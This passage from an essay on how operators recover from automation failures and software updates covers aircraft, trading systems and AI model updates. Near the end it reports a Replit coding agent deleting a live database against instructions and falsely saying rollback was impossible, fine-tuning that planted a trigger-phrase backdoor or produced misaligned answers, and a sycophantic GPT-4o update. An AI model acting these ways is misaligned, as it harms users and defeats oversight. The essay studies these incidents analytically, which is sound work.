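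Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down while its cars are known to break road rules. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses until it had evidence that the update worked, as it later kept them off freeways. It would have lost some rides but would not have had to slow development.

### Where stopping is not safe

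A car on a city street can usually stop without much danger, though this failed when 1,500 cars stopped at once. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and although its automation can hold a steady course for a while, a person or an automated system still has to land it. If the fallback is to hand control to the pilots, the plan again depends on people taking over suddenly, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

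For a missile battery, the safe choice depends on what the object is, and the system may have failed because it misidentified the object. Holding fire, the obvious default, would have saved the Tornado and the F-18, but against a real ballistic missile it could lead to many deaths. Restoring last month's software would not help a crew with ten seconds to decide.

In medicine, the safety of frequent updates and automatic recovery depends on the device. A hospital can switch off the readmission system and have doctors enrol patients by hand for a week with little harm. A ventilator cannot just stop, and a fixed backup setting is safe only if it suits the patient. Rapid updating is therefore easiest to defend where a failure develops slowly or the machine can safely stop, which is also where a human supervisor has the best chance of coping.

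Even if the average improves, police officers, firefighters and remote staff still have to respond to the failures that remain, and they may get less practice as failures become rarer. At four million miles a week, Waymo's reported rate implies two or three injury crashes a week, regardless of fault, in addition to the cars that stall or take a wrong turn into a work zone. During the blackout, emergency workers had to move at least two of the cars. City officials objected that this was not the workers' job, and Waymo's representatives agreed that companies relied too much on first responders. First responders become the system's operators for a few minutes without having chosen the role, and they are unlikely to know what the latest update changed. Waymo has since increased training for its emergency hotline staff and said it would update its training for first responders, so its plan for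 the next blackout depends partly on preparing people.

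## Does recovering from a failure require understanding the system?

A firefighter can move a stalled robotaxi out of the road without knowing why it stalled, as long as somebody has shown her how. If recovery generally works like that, it matters much less that updates leave an operator's mental model out of date, because the operator could rely on a good checklist. But control theory seems to imply that nobody can control a process without an adequate model of it.

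### Process models and checklists

Leveson calls the controller's picture of the process a *process model*, whether the controller is a person or a machine. Dobbe quotes her argument that accidents often occur when this model "does not match the process", and lists four kinds of error that can follow: the controller may do something unsafe, fail to do something necessary, act at the wrong time, or stop a correct action too soon or too late.

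A Waymo car in Austin correctly waited for a school bus but then drove past it too soon because of what a remote worker told it. The worker was wrong about what was happening on the road, so knowing more about Waymo's software would probably not have helped.

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby gave the control theorists' claim a mathematical form, in a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action, and Z the outcome, which depends on both. A good regulator keeps Z as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state:

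R = h(S), for some function h

In the theorem, a "model" is only a function from states to actions, so a checklist that puts an action beside each symptom can qualify, provided that the symptoms identify the state. The person who wrote the checklist needed to understand the system, but the operator who follows it may not need to. The checklist fails if the system enters a state that its author left out, if two states that need different actions look the same to the operator, or if an update changes what an action does.

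Leveson's method for finding such gaps in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is part of her wider theory of accidents, STAMP, which treats safety as a matter of keeping a system within limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the states that could lead to them, then diagrams who controls what. The next step is to identify control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances and work out how each could come about. The cause might lie in the controller's decision rules, its process model, the controlled process, the sensors, the actuators, or a delay between them.

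In the hospital example, the readmission system controls who joins the support programme, and the doctor controls the readmission system. Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI can be both a controller and a controlled process, and that hazards can arise even when it works exactly as its developers trained it. Their analysis covers a simple control structure in normal operation, but does not yet cover systems with several AI agents or AI that modifies its own training. Somebody would also have to redo the analysis whenever developers updated the system in a way that changed a connection in the diagram.

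### An experiment in which understanding helped

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) reports an experiment on whether people operate a device better if they know how it works. The device was a small control panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights, and the aim was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

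Half of the participants learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied a diagram that presented the panel as the weapons control of the Starship Enterprise. In the diagram, power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and the selector determined which one fed the weapon. If one accumulator failed, the other might still work.

| Measure | Learned by rote | Learned how it works |
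|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct responses, all tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses after about a week | 71% | 78% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |
| Shortcuts taken after about a week, where one existed | 16% | 48% |

Learning the diagram took an average of 1,141 seconds but saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so the group that understood the device spent longer in training overall. The saving in learning time was statistically significant for only three procedures. Two of these were the first in which an accumulator failed and the student had to switch to the other. Students who had seen the diagram learned those two in less than half the time the others took.

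Almost everybody got one malfunction wrong. The weapon itself was broken, but a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so there was no point in trying the other accumulator. A week after training, only 11% of the diagram group's responses were correct, compared with 21% of the rote group's. Most people had merged the malfunction procedures into a single rule of trying the other accumulator before giving up. In 28% of the diagram group's errors, compared with 5% of the rote group's, the student wrongly concluded that the device could not work and never pressed the firing button.

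In a second experiment, ten students had to work out the procedures for themselves. Those who knew the diagram needed an average of 7.4 actions to find their first working procedure, when the minimum was seven. Four of the five who had not seen it first found a different procedure, which took them 26 actions when five would have been enough. When there were malfunctions, the diagram group averaged 9.2 actions in the first round and the others 23.1. By the last round the averages were nearly equal, at 8.4 and 8.2. Trial and error eventually worked almost as well as understanding, but in this experiment students could press the wrong button without causing any harm.

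Kieras then tested which part of the explanation had helped. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984), he divided 30 students into four groups. Two groups learned which control connected to which component, one with the Star Trek story and one without. A third read a similar amount about the weapon's imaginary physics but nothing about its controls, and the fourth received no explanation. Students who knew the connections averaged 6.3 actions per problem, and the story made no difference. Students who did not know them averaged 21.0, and learning the physics gave no statistically significant benefit.

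The groups without the connections had only five students each, so a small benefit from the physics could have gone unnoticed. But the difference between 6.3 and 21.0 is large. Kieras calls the useful part "system topology", meaning what is connected to what. An operator can learn this narrow kind of structural knowledge in minutes.

### Experiments in which theory did not help

Nancy Morris and William Rouse got a less encouraging result with a more complicated task in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (1985). Their participants used PLANT, a computer simulation of a production process, and had to maintain production while diagnosing familiar and unfamiliar faults. All received minimal instructions. One group also learned guidelines for operating the plant, another learned the principles relating its variables, and another learned both.

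A written test confirmed that the groups had learned different things, but no group had better production than the others. People who had the guidelines kept the plant steadier. *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), Morris's dissertation on the same experiment, reports that the principles had no apparent effect. Operators most need help when a fault is unfamiliar, but neither the guidelines nor the principles helped them diagnose one, since all four groups did about equally well.

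*On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) reviews work on process control, electronics repair and mathematics, and finds little evidence that teaching theory improves performance. In process control it sometimes made performance worse. A 1959 study found that just after their training, electronics technicians knew the most theory and were worst at finding faults. Three years later they had forgotten theory and become better at the job. A 1977 review of seven studies found that scores on tests of theory and job knowledge did not correlate with performance at work.

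Another review by the same pair focuses on troubleshooting. According to a summary in *Troubleshooting*, a reference page on instructional design, the review concluded that the surest way to get people to use a strategy is to turn it into a procedure. It also found that people do better when somebody shows them how to apply what they know.

Rouse and Morris describe a limit to checklists, though. If a system is very complex, or a completely unexpected situation may arise, it may be impossible to write a procedure that anyone can show will work. Twenty years later, Jonassen and Hung (2006) judged in *Learning to Troubleshoot* that neither theory-based nor procedure-based courses had given learners skills they could transfer to new faults.

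The two sets of experiments disagree less than they appear to. Kieras's students benefited from learning which switch affected which part, but gained little from the physics. Many of the courses that Rouse and Morris reviewed taught subjects such as thermodynamics, which a technician could apply to a decision about a valve only through a long chain of inferences. The principles taught in PLANT were more specific but still did not help. PLANT's operators also had to keep a process running while they thought, whereas Kieras's device did not change until a student acted on it.

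In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen suggest designing displays that do not make operators reason harder than the task requires but still help them when they need to work something out. An operator could then follow a rule for a familiar fault and, when the rule did not fit, turn to a picture of how the system's parts are connected.

### What Boeing expected of 737 MAX pilots

The 737 MAX is a severe test of the claim that a checklist is enough. Its MCAS software moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again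 five seconds later. They could also disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches located between them, but then had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. It assumed that if the software activated by mistake, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser", a fault they already trained for, and follow the existing checklist. The cause would not matter, because the checklist always ended with using the cutout switches and trimming by hand. Boeing did discuss MCAS with Indonesian regulators in April 2017, when they were validating the aircraft, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee.

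Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that these tests left out the other effects of the faulty sensor that set off MCAS. On a real flight, the sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree. These warnings pointed to other checklists. Without them, the tests could not show whether a crew would pick out the right symptom among several.

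The movement also looked different from the continuous unwanted movement that Boeing expected pilots to recognise as a runaway stabiliser. MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped, responded to the pilot's switches, and then started again. A crew could reasonably have thought it was dealing with something else.

### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off for Jakarta in a 737 MAX whose left sensor read about 20° higher than its right one. The stick shaker ran for the entire flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and the pilots countered it with their electric trim switches. They noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself only after several rounds of this. The captain then turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, and the problem stopped. When he turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost at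 once, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand all the way to Jakarta.

The captain did not know that MCAS existed, but he switched the motor off and on and found that the trouble came through the electric trim system. He needed no further diagnosis to fly the aircraft. He knew which switch disconnected which part, the kind of knowledge that had helped Kieras's students. He also had time to run this test, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit could help to watch.

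This recovery saved the flight but did not make the aircraft safe. The NTSB reports that the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a light for another system. Its list of what he reported does not include the stick shaker or the stabiliser's movements. The pilots had managed without a diagnosis, but someone on the ground needed one, and the crew did not pass on the information that would have helped most.

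The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and the same warnings began. They countered MCAS with their electric switches, as the previous crew had done, but did not use the cutout switches. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and leaving them out would have kept MCAS inactive, as it was designed not to operate with the flaps out. The pilots had no way of knowing this, and they retracted the flaps. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

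Lack of time does not fully explain this crash, because the pilots had kept the aircraft under control for about ten minutes (Fortune, 2018). Roger Cox, a retired American accident investigator, told the magazine he wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next had not. Part of the answer may lie in how the crew shared what it knew. The captain had been countering MCAS successfully, but when he handed control to the first officer, he did not mention how often he had needed to trim the nose up (*What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX, Crew And Maintenance*, 2019). AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the official finding that the malfunction led to events the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve".

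Knowing about MCAS might well have saved the Lion Air pilots, since they could have left the flaps out or gone straight to the cutout switches. But the existing checklist, which didn't mention MCAS, could also have saved them. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance as issues*, Indonesian investigators named nine factors that together caused the crash, including poor maintenance and training, and suggested that removing any one of them might have prevented it.

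After that crash, US regulators ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a faulty sensor. Pilots were to use the runaway-stabiliser checklist and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed shortly after take-off, and MCAS activated twice. This time the pilots discussed the cutout switches and used them, as the new guidance advised.

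When they did so, the stabiliser was still set nose-down, because the captain had only partly reversed MCAS's movements. Cutting out the motor stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric trim switches, which were the easiest way to correct the setting. The pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim by hand but found that it did not work. The aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the manual trim wheel harder to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the crew seems to have switched the motor back on. The pilots briefly trimmed the nose up twice. Five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

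The Ethiopian crew diagnosed the failure correctly, or closely enough to choose the right checklist. They also needed to return the stabiliser to a safe position before they cut out the motor, while the electric switches still worked. The American directive mentioned this in a note, as something pilots could do. A pilot who understood that the switches and MCAS drove the same motor, and that speed made the hand wheel harder to turn, could have worked out why the order mattered. A clearer checklist could have required pilots to move the stabiliser first. Either the understanding or the checklist would have had to work within a few minutes, while the stick shaker was active and the aircraft was close to the ground.

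Three flights are too few to separate the effects of knowledge, procedure and time, especially as the crews differed in other ways and the Ethiopian sensor error was much larger. But the first Lion Air crew shows that people can recover control without understanding the cause of a failure, and the Ethiopian crew shows that a warning and the right checklist may not be enough. The NTSB compared the crashes with the 2009 crash of Air France 447, in which a series of messages about a different fault did not lead the crew to the right procedure. It recommended displays that show pilots which action to take first when several warnings appear together.

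### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the sequence of events in an October 2013 order against the firm.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split large customer orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 developers moved the code that counted completed trades to determine when Power Peg should stop. They did not test Power Peg again, since nobody was using it.

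In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new programme on the New York Stock Exchange. The developers reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg. In the new code, it meant that the order was eligible for the programme. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so it started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer received the signal to stop.

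Knight's staff could see that something was badly wrong but did not know where the fault was. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Customers' orders still carried the flag, so these servers also began to run Power Peg. In all, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks.

The staff acted sensibly given their diagnosis, but the diagnosis was wrong. When a system fails on the day of an update, it is reasonable to suspect the update, and restoring the old version usually helps. Here the new code was sound, and the old version was dangerous because other parts of the system had changed. To choose correctly, the staff needed to know that one server differed from the rest and that the flag used to have another meaning. They could not have learned either fact from general expertise in trading software or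 from years of experience of how SMARS normally behaved.

Knight's staff could also have limited the damage without knowing any of this, by disconnecting SMARS from the market and investigating afterwards. The Commission criticised Knight for having no procedures to guide staff through such an incident. A rule to stop trading first would have left customers' orders unfilled, but with Knight losing roughly $10 million a minute, it would have been worthwhile almost immediately. Pilots cannot stop flying and investigate afterwards, so a simple rule could have done more for Knight than for the crews of the 737 MAX.

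### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 an AI agent gave its user false information about how to recover from its own mistake. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It still ran commands that deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

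When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on one could not delete the other.

The failure was easy to detect, and one command could fix it. The danger was that Lemkin's understanding of the recovery tools came from the system that had just failed. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand or abandoned the project. A language model can fluently describe what a rollback will do without having checked, so its answer was weak evidence. Trying the rollback was more informative, just as the Lion Air captain learned more by moving the cutout switches than he could have learned from the warnings. A cautious user would first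 copy whatever data remained, because a failed recovery attempt can make things worse, as it did at Knight.

### What each step of recovery needs

Detecting a failure depends more on knowing the task than on knowing the system. The pilots, Knight's traders and Lemkin all noticed that something was wrong without understanding the fault. But these failures were conspicuous, as reported failures tend to be. Practice at the task may help an operator notice less obvious failures, such as the readmission system's errors on elderly patients, but the evidence is mixed. Rouse and Morris describe one study in which people who had controlled a system by hand were later better at spotting its failures, and another whose results seemed to show nearly the opposite.

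How much the operator needs to know about the system's structure depends on the purpose of the diagnosis. To bring a failing system under control, she usually has to find out which part to isolate, and a map of how the parts connect helps more with this than a theory of how they work. Somebody has to find the cause before the system goes back into service, but the operator can leave that to engineers if she records what she saw and did. The first Lion Air crew worked out which part to isolate, but the aircraft flew again before anyone had found the cause.

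An operator can carry out a recovery from a checklist, without understanding the system, if the checklist's author anticipated the failure, the operator can recognise it, and the steps work in the state the system has reached. Otherwise, she has to know what each control does, what else it disables, and whether she can undo it. If there is a safe way to stop the system, a rule to stop it before investigating is often enough.

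Updates threaten some of these kinds of knowledge more than others. A doctor's sense of which patients are likely to return to hospital still holds after the readmission system is updated, but a checklist or a map of the connections can become wrong without anyone noticing, as happened when Knight's flag acquired a second meaning. Developers who want to update often could therefore protect recovery by keeping a few controls the same in every version. If the switch that suspends automatic enrolment always does exactly that, and always leaves the doctor able to enrol patients by hand, she can use it safely even after an update she knows nothing about.

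## How much do updates and fine-tuning change an AI system's behaviour?

In Bansal and colleagues' tests of ordinary retraining, the new models failed on 24% to 60% of the cases the old models had got right, but the old models were unusually weak. Researchers have since made similar measurements on much larger systems, including language models released in 2026.

### Why retraining moves errors

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Suppose most elderly patients in the hospital's records take several medicines. A model could predict readmission mainly from age or mainly from the number of medicines, and be right equally often. The two models would disagree about an 84-year-old who takes nothing and a 30-year-old with ten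 prescriptions. Adding another year of records, or training on the same records in a different order, can be enough to change which model training produces. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would see almost no difference.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compares two copies of an image-recognition network, ResNet-152, that differed only in the random numbers with which their training began. Both correctly labelled 78.3% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one copy with the other would leave the accuracy unchanged, but the labels on about 5.2% of the images would change from right to wrong, and about as many would change from wrong to right.

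*Negative flips* are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Even large improvements do not eliminate them. When Yan and colleagues compared AlexNet, an older network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, about 3% of the images flipped from right to wrong.

Yan and colleagues report flips as a share of all cases, while some later studies report them as a share of the cases the old version got right. The second measure equals one minus the compatibility score and better indicates how often an operator's old trust would be misplaced.

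### Flip rates in language models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured flips in five updates to open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table gives flips as a share of the questions the old version got right, with the change in overall accuracy in brackets, in percentage points.

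| Update | Knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% (+2.1) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 5.2% (+7.5) | 13.5% (+2.8) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 10.1% (+2.2) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 14.0% (+9.4) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 11.7% (+8.5) |
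| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

The change in accuracy is a poor guide to how many answers flipped. Gemma gained 14 points on the knowledge questions, yet the new version got a quarter of the questions the old one had answered correctly wrong. However, the old models answered only 28% to 42% of the knowledge questions correctly and had to answer without reasoning first, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Few answers flipped on school maths, where the Qwen models were already good.

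Some flips are also noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of Llama and Qwen the same 2,000 questions ten times each. For Llama, comparing a single answer from each version would have missed 42% of the changes that repeated questioning revealed, and a quarter of the changes it did flag would have been within the range of normal variation.

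After allowing for noise, Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 did reliably better than Llama 3 on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. The overall gain of 1.6 points hides these changes. Llama got better at economics, law and psychology but worse at physics, so a physics teacher who relied on it would have had a worse assistant after the update, even though its developer could truthfully call the update an improvement. Qwen 3 got worse at law, though a shuffling test showed that chance could have produced as many losses as Qwen had.

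The most recent figures cover commercial models. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the results with human grades. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the model. The share of grades that changed from right to wrong was 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini.

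The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the old model's correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades, because the old model was right only about 58% of the time and accuracy fell by about 21 points. On that reading, the new model got wrong nearly half of the grades the old model got right. Many of these errors may be small, because a 2 where the human assessor gave a 3 counts as wrong. With more detailed instructions, which had the model first judge whether the passage answered a list of questions, only 11.5% of the grades flipped and overall accuracy rose slightly.

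Yu and colleagues also looked for patterns in the new errors of the Gemini Flash models. With the simpler instructions, the newer version's most common new error was giving too much weight to a single keyword or detail. With the detailed procedure, it was grading slightly relevant passages as irrelevant. Gemini 3.8 Flash, itself one of the models under study, sorted the errors into types, and the researchers checked only 50 of its decisions. If the patterns are right, a person could learn some of them fairly quickly, for example that the new version is too strict.

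Sheng and Lu found that, on the knowledge questions, flips fell mainly on answers the old model was already unsure about. When a flipped answer and an unflipped one were picked at random, the old model had been less confident about the flipped one 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval, a small set of programming problems, the figure was 44% to 64%, which is close to chance. A programmer who checked only the answers the old model was unsure about would therefore miss many of the new errors.

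### Reducing negative flips

One remedy is to give more weight in training to the cases the old model got right, as Bansal and colleagues did. Yan and colleagues tried this on image classifiers and measured the share of all images that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. It fell only from 6.44% to 5.72% on ImageNet, and rose from 7.77% to 11.07% on a collection of wildlife photographs.

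Their own method, *focal distillation*, gives the new model more to copy. For each image x, a network produces a list of scores, s(x), one for each possible label. The method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss L:

L + [α + β · 1(old model right on x)] · ½‖s_new(x) − s_old(x)‖²

The last part measures how far the new model's scores are from the old model's. The weight α applies to every image, and β adds extra weight for images the old model labelled correctly. The new model therefore learns the right label and also which wrong labels the old model gave relatively high scores. If β were zero, the new model would copy the old model's wrong answers as strongly as its right ones.

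Focal distillation cut flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of all images, while the error rate barely changed, from 30.3% to 30.5%. As a share of the images the old model got right, flips fell from about 9% to 3%. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut flips further, to 1.70% of all images, but required about 16 times as many parameters.

In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues developed an adapter for language models that reduced flips by up to 40%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a training method for image classifiers. It is meant to preserve the gap between a model's score for the right label and its score for the next-best label, since a small gap is easy to reverse.

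These methods help only if the developer uses them. An organisation that buys a model could instead keep the old version and send it the riskiest cases. Sheng and Lu simulated this for three updates, redirecting 10% of the cases to the old model. In the best result, this caught 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two updates it produced no net gain, because the old model also got some of the redirected cases wrong.

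### ChatGPT in 2023 and unannounced changes since

The best-known early study of changing language models is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recounts that the share of its programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Asking the same version again changed far fewer answers, 2.8% and 7.0% according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

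The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. A person could delete the marks and run the program, but the test counted the marked code as a failure. Chen and colleagues themselves attributed part of the fall in accuracy on prime numbers to the newer model's weaker response to the instruction to reason step by step.

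Whether a model has lost an ability or just responds differently to the same instructions matters less to an operator at the moment of the update, because a program that feeds code written by GPT-4 straight into another system breaks either way. The difference matters more when she tries to restore the old performance. She may be able to do that by rewording her instructions if the model still has the ability, but she would need another model if it doesn't.

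Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI labelled as different, but companies do not always identify changes so clearly. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list of which dated version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model in use was the one described in its safety documents.

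Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 access points for language models and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words or word fragments. They found 37 suspected changes, slightly under one per access point per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 access points, which suggests that a company can keep a fixed version stable if it wants to. The test is very sensitive and cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, so users might not have noticed many of these changes.

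An AI system's behaviour can change noticeably while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

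Developers often find that fixing one fault creates others. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) cites interviews with practitioners who fixed one problem and then saw the model start failing in unrelated ways. It also cites another study in which practitioners avoided or limited updates because they feared this.

Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour unrelated to its purpose. In a 2023 study, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used and harmless set of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from about 5% to about 32%.

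In experiments on emergent misalignment, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

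In a control experiment, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become misaligned, so the flawed code alone does not explain the effect. Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. This version gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and otherwise behaved normally. An operator could use such a system for months and form a mental model that was accurate until somebody typed the phrase.

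Later work made the effect stronger and easier to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers reported the same year that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it, so repair can be quick once somebody notices the problem.

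These researchers deliberately chose bad training data, so a hospital that fine-tuned its readmission system on heart patients would have no reason to expect a similar result. Qi and colleagues' result is closer to ordinary practice because their data were harmless. In both cases, a developer who tested only the skill targeted by the fine-tuning would have missed the side effect.

### Updates that surprised their developers

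On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up.

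OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week.

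This partly supports Mitchell and colleagues' prediction of a feedback loop in which training on users' approval makes a system harder to oversee. Here, that approval helped produce answers that people liked but should not have trusted. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had no warning to be more careful.

Anthropic took longer to find the cause of a decline in its Claude models later that year. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, but the company found these reports hard to tell apart from ordinary complaints. It opened an investigation in late August and found three bugs in its infrastructure. These bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses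 too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes and put remedies in place by 12 September, about five weeks after users began to notice the problem.

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic again found three separate causes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, on 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. The other two causes were a caching bug and new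 restrictions in the agent's instructions.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the three changes to Claude Code reached different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms. Anthropic could not reproduce the problem at first, either in its own use of the product or in its tests. It had resolved all three issues by 20 April, nearly seven weeks after the first change, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

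The underlying model had not changed, so a programmer who checked its version number would have wrongly concluded that the agent was the same as before. Her sense that its work had become worse was better evidence, but she could not have determined from it which of the three changes was responsible. OpenAI could recover within days partly because it had one recent update to reverse. Rollback is much slower when several changes overlap and nobody knows which one to undo.

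In all three incidents, many users had noticed the problem, and companies are more likely to publish an explanation when that happens. Less noticeable changes, such as a slight decline in performance on one kind of medical question, could go uninvestigated for longer.

### Over-the-air updates to driver assistance

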